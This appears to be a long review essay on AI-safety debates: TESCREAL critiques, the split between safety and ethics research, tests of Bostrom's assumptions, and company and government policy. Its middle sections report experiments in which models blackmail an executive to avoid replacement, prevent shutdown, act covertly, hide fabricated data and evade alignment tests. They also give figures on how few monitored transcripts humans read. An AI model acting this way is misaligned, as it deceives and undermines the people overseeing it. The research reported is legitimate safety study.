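In a 2024 article, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, whose followers wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their view, the seven movements inherited the eugenicists' ideas about IQ and their wish to create superior beings, and the pursuit of AGI is the latest form of that wish.

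Some of this history is right, as the Extropians mailing list shows. But it doesn't account for Wiener, whose 1960 warning had nothing to do with improving the human species.

Even a complete history wouldn't settle whether the argument is correct. The statistician Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, but researchers who look for racial bias in algorithms rightly use statistical methods he developed, because the methods work.

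Knowing where an argument came from can still help a critic decide where to look for mistakes. Bostrom's takeoff formula treats intelligence as a single quantity, and people used to thinking about IQ may accept that too easily. A critic can then check whether the argument works without that assumption.

Häggström calls the article "grievance archaeology" and accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting a quotation dishonestly. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had said that superhuman AI was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. He added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", but Gebru and Torres left that part out. Silva and Oduro end the quotation at the same place.

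Torres also argues that safety researchers who now want to slow AI down can't be trusted, because they will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think alignment is solved. Häggström admits he found this absurd at first but now sees some evidence for it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the letter about extinction and kept racing. Their actions are a better reason for distrust than the origins of anyone's ideas.

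Häggström makes the same mistake. He suggests that some AI ethics researchers dismiss existential risk because their politics leads them to see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and a danger that would kill everybody doesn't fit that view. He labels this speculation. Like the eugenics argument, it may explain why someone holds a belief, but it isn't evidence for or against that belief.

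### Whose harm counts

Silva and Oduro accept Gebru and Torres's history and add a testable prediction. They start from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats the well-off white man as though he represented all of humanity. If AI safety has inherited this habit, they reason, it will treat dangers to well-off white men as catastrophes and harm to Black people as mere bias.

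One study used a language model to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. Of the 2,182 the model classed as safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers.

The first of these results is weaker than it looks. Silva and Oduro told the model to class social bias as ethics unless the paper mainly studied it as a safety problem of the most advanced systems, so a paper about racial bias could hardly ever count as a safety paper. They acknowledge the problem and say they don't rest their case on how the model classed each paper, but their count of safety papers that mention race still depends on those classifications. The vocabulary result is better evidence because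 the model coded vocabulary separately.

Their best evidence is a small group of papers about safety measures that went wrong. For instance, filters for toxic language harmed people who speak African American English. The researchers who found this presented it as an ethical problem, but a filter that wrongly silences harmless people is also a faulty safety measure, and engineers who test filters should know about it.

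About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. Only 1.1% studied people, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers, and 0.4% included audits, compared with 4.9% of the ethics papers.

The usual defence is that extinction would kill everyone, so preventing it protects Black people too. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is a good answer to the charge that safety researchers only want to save people like themselves, but it doesn't help a patient whom an algorithm turns away today.

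Whether the next million dollars should go to addressing long-term or present harms depends largely on how much it would reduce the chance of extinction, which nobody knows. A reduction of one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, while a reduction of one in a billion would save eight. No experiment could tell these two cases apart. Longtermists would also count future generations, which makes both figures far larger. Häggström has become less keen on that argument in public debate. He thinks it is simpler to tell people that AI may kill them and their families within years, but that argument also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

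Another of Silva and Oduro's results complicates their case. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about controlling hostile AI systems, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. The largest groups were about how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave well. Such work could help prevent either kind of harm. If safety researchers at these conferences neglect racism, an obsession with catastrophe is at most part of the reason.

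### How far apart the two fields are

In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap between safety and ethics research. They took papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They called a paper "pure" if it matched keywords from only one field. They then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection.

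One study found that 83.1% of collaborations among AI safety and AI ethics researchers stayed within one field. It counted 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors. If these authors had all collaborated equally often and without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field, so the sizes of the two groups don't explain the separation.

But the figure seems to say nothing about the people in the middle. Just over half of the authors, 2,328 of them, had matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' stayed in their own field. For every collaboration between the fields, that gives 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share that stays within a field is then

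(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly and leaves no room for a third group, so Roytburg and Miller almost certainly either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one side. Some mixed authors may only have used a word from each list, but others must be the people who connect the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this fragility comes from a few prolific people who connect researchers regardless of field. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is better evidence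 that the fields are separate.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed AI safety papers and found that, of eight kinds of risk, the papers addressed "undesirable behavior" least often. This category includes corrigibility, the topic closest to Bostrom's concerns. Their search ended in November 2023, so it missed most of the research that followed ChatGPT.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's picture of the field is very different from Silva and Oduro's, mainly because the two pairs defined AI safety differently. Silva and Oduro put work on the reliability of ordinary systems in a separate class. By their rules, much of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's largest group, research on noisy or unusual data, wouldn't be AI safety. Neither count can settle what AI safety is, because each started from a definition of it. But both suggest that research on Bostrom's original problem is a small part of peer-reviewed work.

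Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that treating AI safety as the study of existential risk is harmful. They say it can exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and give the public a false idea of the field. They also say it may lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to oppose safety measures in general.

### What AI safety should mean

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of AI safety would be best. Under what they call the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to research on catastrophes from future systems. They think many researchers would agree with the first if asked but act on the second.

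They prefer the first definition, partly because it explains what existing research has in common. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such things. A method for seeing what happens inside a model may help with both problems, so it would be odd to call the work safety research in one case but not the other.

They also think the broad definition would prevent more harm. A community that ranks all projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent has more to choose from than one that ranks them the same way but first excludes everything unrelated to catastrophe, so it should do at least as well. The narrow definition also rewards researchers for how they describe their work. If two teams ran the same experiment, only the one that added a paragraph about future superintelligence would count as doing AI safety.

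Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out. They answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect it doesn't.

This answer depends on people being able to judge how much harm a project will prevent. They can do that fairly well for a hospital algorithm but hardly at all for superintelligence. A community that wants measurable results may therefore drift towards work on present harms, even when the distant ones matter more. A separate field is one way to protect work that nobody can evaluate yet, but it may also protect bad work.

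Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a stronger case for their practical advice, which doesn't require ranking the two kinds of harm. They want researchers who study either kind to publish in the same places, and companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The people who found that toxicity filters harm some speakers could then tell the people who build filters.

Their definition would still not cover all of AI ethics. Even if a system caused no further harm, ethical questions would remain about who has the right to use AI to make decisions about other people and what a company owes to those it has already harmed.

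### Dropping "near-term" and "long-term"

People often call AI ethics the study of near-term issues and AI safety the study of long-term ones. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both worked on the future of AI at Cambridge, argued in 2019 that this split hid how much the two sets of concerns had in common.

In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are, and how extreme. Neither label would fit well if a terrorist used a chatbot that is already on sale to make a biological weapon, because the technology would be current and the harm extreme. The labels would also fit poorly if doctors slowly lost the ability to diagnose patients without a computer, since the harm from that current technology might take decades and be moderate.

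Häggström wants to drop the labels for another reason. In 2020 the best-known forecast put the median date for AI that could transform the world about thirty years away, but by 2024 many forecasts put it less than ten years away. He thinks "long-term" is a confusing label for something many experts expect this decade. His argument will only persuade people who trust those forecasts, whereas Prunkl and Whittlestone's works for any forecast.

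Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Gyevnar's co-author, has questioned whether existential risk has to come from a sudden disaster. She calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken a society until it can't survive a shock it once could have. For example, forged videos might destroy trust in elections, automated hacking might make banks and power grids unreliable, and governments might use AI to watch and silence their critics. A pandemic or a war might then bring down institutions that would have coped ten years earlier.

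Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't require machines to have goals of their own, so it doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence. By contrast, even in Christiano's gradual scenario, AI systems pursue the wrong targets. If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who studies surveillance or misinformation may already be working on existential risk, and researchers on long-term and present harms have less reason to compete.

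It is hard to show that the harms add up, because societies also adapt by passing laws, fixing software and learning to distrust videos. And a collapse is existential only if people never recover from it. In Bostrom's scenario they couldn't recover, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop anyone from replacing it. An accumulative account needs another reason why the survivors couldn't rebuild, and that is harder to find when nothing is trying to stop them.

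## How language models tested the early assumptions

When Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, nobody could test his premises on a machine that wrote software or held a conversation. By late 2026 several companies sold such machines, which they had built in a way that he and MIRI hadn't expected. Bostrom and MIRI had pictured a machine that starts with a goal its programmers installed, becomes very good at reasoning, and works out what people are like along the way, whereas a language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

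There is now evidence about four of the early assumptions: that human values would be hard to convey to a machine, that capable systems would seek survival or power as a means to other things, that one project might improve itself far beyond its rivals, and that the problem was decades away.

### Whether human values are hard to convey

Yudkowsky used to explain the difficulty with a story about a genie. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be further from its centre. The genie might grant exactly this wish by hurling her out of the building. You also wanted her alive and unburned, but a wish that covered everything you care about would be very long. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

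GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, usually did what people meant, unlike the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Matthew Barnett wrote in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should therefore expect alignment to be easier than they had thought.

Barnett thought that the problem MIRI had called "value identification" had become easier. He took this to mean producing a function that can evaluate how good any outcome is. A machine that understands people isn't enough, because it might lie about what it knows or keep quiet. GPT-4 would answer when asked, and Barnett thought its moral judgement was approaching an average person's, though he didn't claim that it cared about people. He expected that programmers could soon use a similar model as the function that MIRI had said would be hard to write.

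Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting it to want those things. A con man may understand what his victim wants without wanting the victim to have it. On this view, the genie story was about how much a machine's preferences have to contain, and the more they contain, the more ways there are to get them wrong.

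Bensinger asked for a specific way that good language skills could help solve part of the problem. Someone else on MIRI's side pointed out that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. Critics replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. One of them suggested making systems think out loud in English so people could read their reasoning. Companies have since done this, and OpenAI's monitors now rely partly on that reasoning, so language skills have proved useful for at least one safeguard.

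The early texts support both sides. Yudkowsky and Bensinger are right that the distinction between understanding the intended goals and pursuing them is old. MIRI's research agenda stated that even if a system was clever enough to figure out the intended goals, its makers would still have to build it to pursue them. Bostrom had made the same argument about a machine that knows what we meant by "make us happy".

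But the same agenda called it implausible that anyone could write out an operator's full intentions in a form a machine could use, even for simple tasks. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger's essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" described a machine that follows its code exactly. He wrote that its programmers can't just tell it to become friendly, because they would have to put that sentence into code and the machine would have no way to interpret what they meant by it. Language models changed this by letting people give a machine a vague English sentence and usually get a sensible reading of it.

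MIRI's writers had thought both parts were hard, but one turned out to be much easier than they expected. A reviewer looking back at Barnett's post wrote that around 2007, people on the forum assumed that only a superintelligence could work out human values, and that by then it would be too late to make use of them. People on MIRI's side also conceded that they hadn't expected machines to handle language this well before they could match people at science.

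It is less clear how much this helps. Suppose a model wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. That error rate is fine for checking a few plans a person has written, but a powerful machine that searches through a million harmful plans for ones the model will approve will find about a thousand. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since Yudkowsky had asked in his essay only for the judgements you would make yourself. That is a fair reading of the essay, but its standard may be too low for a machine that searches this hard.

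Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, granted that current models care about our preferences but doubted that they do so robustly. He said he would be more optimistic if companies could make models that nobody can jailbreak, without adding filters. There is also evidence that a model can know what a user wants and do something else. The OpenAI model that left itself instructions to invent financial data also left instructions to hide this, which would have been pointless if the user wouldn't have minded.

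Nobody yet has a good way to tell whether a model prefers something or merely predicts that people do, because researchers can't reliably find a goal inside a large network.

### Whether capable systems seek survival or power

Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to avoid being switched off. In 2025 researchers began to put language models in similar situations on purpose.

Anthropic published the best-known experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. It gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Nobody had told the models to protect themselves. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

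Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they would be shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade explicitly told o3 to allow the shutdown, the model still prevented it in seven.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought the models might simply be confused about which instruction mattered more. They repeated the test after making clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the models stopped resisting. Palisade later found that some newer models interfered with the shutdown even when told not to, up to 97% of the time.

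Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is good evidence against the idea that these models have a deep wish to survive. It is weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, because his robot had no such wish either. Its only goal was to win at chess, much as o3 may only have been trying to finish its maths. However, o3 may not have reasoned about ends and means at all. If its training rewarded it for getting past obstacles, it may have treated the shutdown as another.

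In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that they had trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from the user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made it behave better. They couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

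The main objection to all these experiments is that the scenarios were contrived. Anthropic's researchers left the models few options besides blackmail and put the evidence of the affair right in front of them. The researchers said they knew of no such case in real use. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may respond to such a scenario by continuing it as a thriller would.

Anthropic partly tested that explanation by asking Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. We'd expect the opposite from a model that was just playing along with a story, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate.

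A contrived test can still matter if enough people use the model. Suppose one conversation in a million puts a model in a similar position, and it then acts against someone 96% of the time. A company that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about 96 such cases daily. Only the 96% figure comes from the experiments, and nobody knows how often real conversations resemble the test scenario.

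People would not necessarily notice, either. In Anthropic's internal use of its agents, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them, according to Apollo's report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). This implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read roughly one in every one or two million.

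Some experiments from 2026 tested the people and methods that are supposed to catch a misaligned model. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, Hacker-Opus, and according to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the models the company used. In another trial, AI agents helped people make decisions while under secret orders to favour one option, and the people chose that option 86% of the time. To judge how much the agents influenced them, we'd need to know how many would have chosen it anyway. Researchers had made the models misbehave in both cases, so the results show that bad behaviour can be hard to detect but don't show that it is common.

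Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, access to the most capable models they use internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge. This was an expert assessment of what could happen, and METR didn't claim to have found such a group.

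The break-ins of July 2026 are harder to dismiss as contrived, because nobody designed the tests to get agents to attack outside companies. But no one has shown that a model in ordinary use has tried to gain power in order to pursue its own goal later.

### Whether one project could pull far ahead

Bostrom thought an intelligence explosion might give one project control of the world. AI systems now do a good deal of the work of designing AI, so people can start to measure the effect.

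Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. Claude also writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its main codebase. In OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents do 5.7 days of work for every day of human work.

These figures measure activity, and a company can write a lot of code without making faster progress. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still choose the general direction of research and decide what to release. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only important task left for a person was setting the direction.

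METR tried to measure progress itself, spending about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main finding was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

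We can compare this with Bostrom's crossover, the point at which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, or over 50%. Suppose progress used to run at 1 and now runs at 1.9. If AI caused all of the 0.9 increase, it would account for 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%, of current progress, which is not far below the crossover. If AI caused just over half of the increase, its share would be about 24%. At the top of METR's range, the share could be as high as 1.8 / 2.8, or 64%, which is above the crossover. AI was already helping a little before October 2025, so all of these shares may be slightly too low.

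Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That sounds inconsistent with progress that has only doubled. The gap could be exaggeration, but it could also come from bottlenecks. If AI speeds up a share f of the work 12 times and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / 12)

With f at 50%, this is 1.8, close to what METR found. It rises to 5.7 at 90% and 12 at 100%. So each further piece of work a company hands over is worth more than the last, which gives the company a strong reason to remove people from the remaining steps.

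METR's estimate has serious limitations. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can mark, and that METR's own staff disagreed about some of the findings. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent growth look faster. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion properly.

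In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the published models could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but the internal models don't fit that reading. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

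On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on the models it expected to build. On 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

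Growth is explosive only if its rate keeps rising, so doubling the pace once isn't enough. In the savings account version of Bostrom's formula, intelligence doubles every 6.9 years if it grows 10% a year, and every 3.6 years if it grows 19%. The economic model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* has two feedback loops that could keep raising the rate even though new ideas get harder to find. Progress in one area of research speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In September 2026 the economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors estimated that such loops were "not currently strong enough". Cunningham then contributed to METR's November assessment. The two results are compatible, since AI can speed up research a good deal without setting off an explosion.

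Also in September, 22 authors published a paper called *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They included the deep learning pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the mostly sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. In the passage Pistillo and colleagues quote, the paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". The list of authors is good evidence that the idea is now respectable, but not much evidence about whether an explosion will happen.

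Researchers still disagree about whether automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the evidence, and also have more reason to believe that their work will change the world. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle the disagreement because each side interprets the data using different assumptions about how AI research works.

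Even an intelligence explosion wouldn't give one project control if its rivals had their own at nearly the same time. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's 30 November estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. This is evidence against one project being far ahead of the rest. But a lead of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lead equals nearly six months of progress at the old pace. Leads in unreleased models may also be larger than outsiders can see.

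So far no company has used a lead the way Bostrom feared. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. *Tech Trenches* is sceptical of Anthropic's claims about pauses in general, since the company sets its own dates and nobody outside can audit them. Amodei also said in November that AI couldn't yet build its own successor but might soon be able to. If he is right, the assumption hasn't been fully tested.

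### Whether the problem was long-term

The dates in Bostrom's book came mainly from a survey he and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by around 2040. Only 170 people answered, and 72 of them had attended conferences on AGI, whose participants were unlikely to think AGI was impossible.

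In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed a broader group, people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It asked about a harder milestone, when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance was about 2061. Both the question and the respondents had changed since 2013, so this result doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic.

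Later surveys are easier to compare. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put almost all of the 2016 questions to authors from the same two conferences, and the forecast date hardly changed, to 2060. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked nearly identical questions of 2,778 researchers from a wider range of conferences and journals, and the date moved to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and is the obvious explanation for a 13-year change in one year, although the wider sample may have contributed. In AI Impacts' survey published in September 2026, the date was 2042.

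That is close to the date from Müller and Bostrom's survey, but the predicted wait is now much shorter. In 2013 their respondents put the milestone about 27 years away, while in 2026 the experts put a more demanding one 16 years away.

These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. If a machine does every task better and more cheaply than people, it can presumably do every job, yet the two answers were 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys. Another is that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. So the trend in answers to one question is more informative than any single date.

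The experts may still be underestimating the pace of progress. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website or fine-tune a language model by 2028. Well before then, Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. The companies themselves expect people to be out of the loop in AI research between 2027 and 2028, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but the companies also use such forecasts to raise money.

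Nobody can determine from a survey when superintelligence will arrive, but companies in 2026 already face part of the problem, because they have to restrain agents that sometimes work against their instructions. MIRI had planned to work out the mathematics of agents before anyone built a dangerous one, and that plan depended on having the decades that many experts once expected.

### The four assumptions in late 2026

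| Assumption | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human values would be hard to convey to a machine | Language models usually understand what people mean and can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Nobody can yet check whether a model will keep acting on those judgements. | Contradicted for conveying values, undecided for making a machine act on them |
| Capable systems would seek survival or power as a means | Models blackmailed people and prevented shutdowns in contrived tests, sometimes in most runs. Clearer instructions stopped some of this. Agents also broke into real companies during tests. | Supported in tests, undecided for ordinary use |
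| One project might pull far ahead by improving itself | METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Leading American companies are still only a few months apart. | Undecided |
| The problem was long-term | The median expert date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from about 2061 to 2042 in ten years. Companies already have to contain their own agents. | Contradicted for controlling AI agents, undecided for superintelligence |

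## How the concern entered company policy and government

Before ChatGPT, hardly any government had an official position on losing control of AI. Less than a year after its release, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a statement that mentioned the problem. By late 2026, companies had written rules about it and an American president had signed a document that called for checks on the "alignment" of AI models, but very little of Bostrom's argument remained.

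### One sentence and a summit

The open letter of 2015 attracted signatures partly because it did not mention extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that was almost entirely about extinction. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and went on to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The preamble was more than twice as long, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In it, the center explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help.

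The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Norvig and Sutskever. No leader from Meta had signed.

The sentence doesn't include how AI might kill everyone, so one signatory could have been thinking of a superintelligence with the wrong goals and another of terrorists using a chatbot to design a virus. The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, but we can't tell from them how many accepted Bostrom's reasons.

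The comparison with nuclear war also shifted responsibility toward governments. Bostrom had written largely about what the builders of a superintelligence should do, but Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted governments to cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear weapons.

That November, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed its declaration, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration comes closest to Bostrom's concern when it warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It says that these issues, like deliberate misuse, could lead to serious, even catastrophic, harm.

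The Bletchley Declaration left out the earlier references to extinction and superintelligence. The countries that signed it were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned bias, privacy and disinformation. They promised to keep studying the risks together, but each could choose its own rules. One commenter on the EA Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* gave the wording "maybe B+", noting that it stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover, and was more impressed by the number of countries that had signed.

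The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The second edition came out in February 2026 and covers eight kinds of risk:

- Four come from malicious use: crime and faked content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons.
- Two are malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Two affect society as a whole: changes in the labour market and threats to people's ability to make their own decisions.

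Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. The experts thought current systems weren't capable enough for this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help. They reported wide disagreement about how likely loss of control was.

This definition is easier to accept than Bostrom's argument because it doesn't require a fast takeoff, a single machine or a decisive lead, so Christiano's gradual scenario also fits. But a minister can't tell from a list of eight risks how to weigh them. Bostrom thought a machine that took over the world would determine the outcome of every other risk on the list, while someone who finds such a takeover implausible may reasonably start with cyberattacks.

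### Thresholds in place of a single decisive moment

Companies needed rules they could apply to the next model. Anthropic published the first well-known set, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company borrowed the idea from biosafety levels, which specify the precautions a laboratory needs for a particular germ.

Anthropic names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, or Anthropic can't rule it out, the company has to apply stricter safeguards, including filters on what the model will answer and better protection against theft of the model.

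Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, though it wasn't sure that the model had crossed its threshold for them. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%.

Bostrom's control problem has to be solved before anyone builds a machine that can stop people from correcting it. A threshold policy divides the work into stages. A company can release a chatbot without a complete theory of human values, and it can put off the hardest requirements until a model comes close to needing them. In 2023 Anthropic hadn't yet written its rules for the levels above the one it later applied to Opus 4. It warned that those rules might depend on unsolved research problems, such as showing from a model's inner workings that it was unlikely to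 do something catastrophic.

Thresholds only work if the tests give enough warning. The original policy called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. That is sensible if abilities improve fairly smoothly, but in Bostrom's fast takeoff a model could pass several thresholds between tests. Thresholds also depend on the model showing testers what it can do. A model that helps with biological weapons usually has no reason to hide this, because the danger comes from its user, but a model with bad goals of its own does. Thresholds are therefore better suited to misuse than to the treacherous turn.

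OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks of the same kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write similar frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

California made part of this compulsory in September 2025. Its law SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model evading the control of its developer or user. This threshold is far lower than Bostrom's for an existential disaster, which even the deaths of a billion people might not have met, and it allows the law to cover accidents that a court might one day have to examine.

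### The pledge to pause

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its policy could require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. This part of the policy best addressed Bostrom's worry about a race.

The company dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to pause for lack of safeguards unless it has a significant lead. It also promises to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap for its safety work.

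Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. That could happen, but a promise to pause only with a significant lead means little when the leading American companies are a few months apart, and companies in a close race are the most likely to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has such a lead.

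The old pledge was weaker than it looked because Anthropic also wrote the thresholds and could change them. But if the company had broken the pledge, outsiders could have pointed to it.

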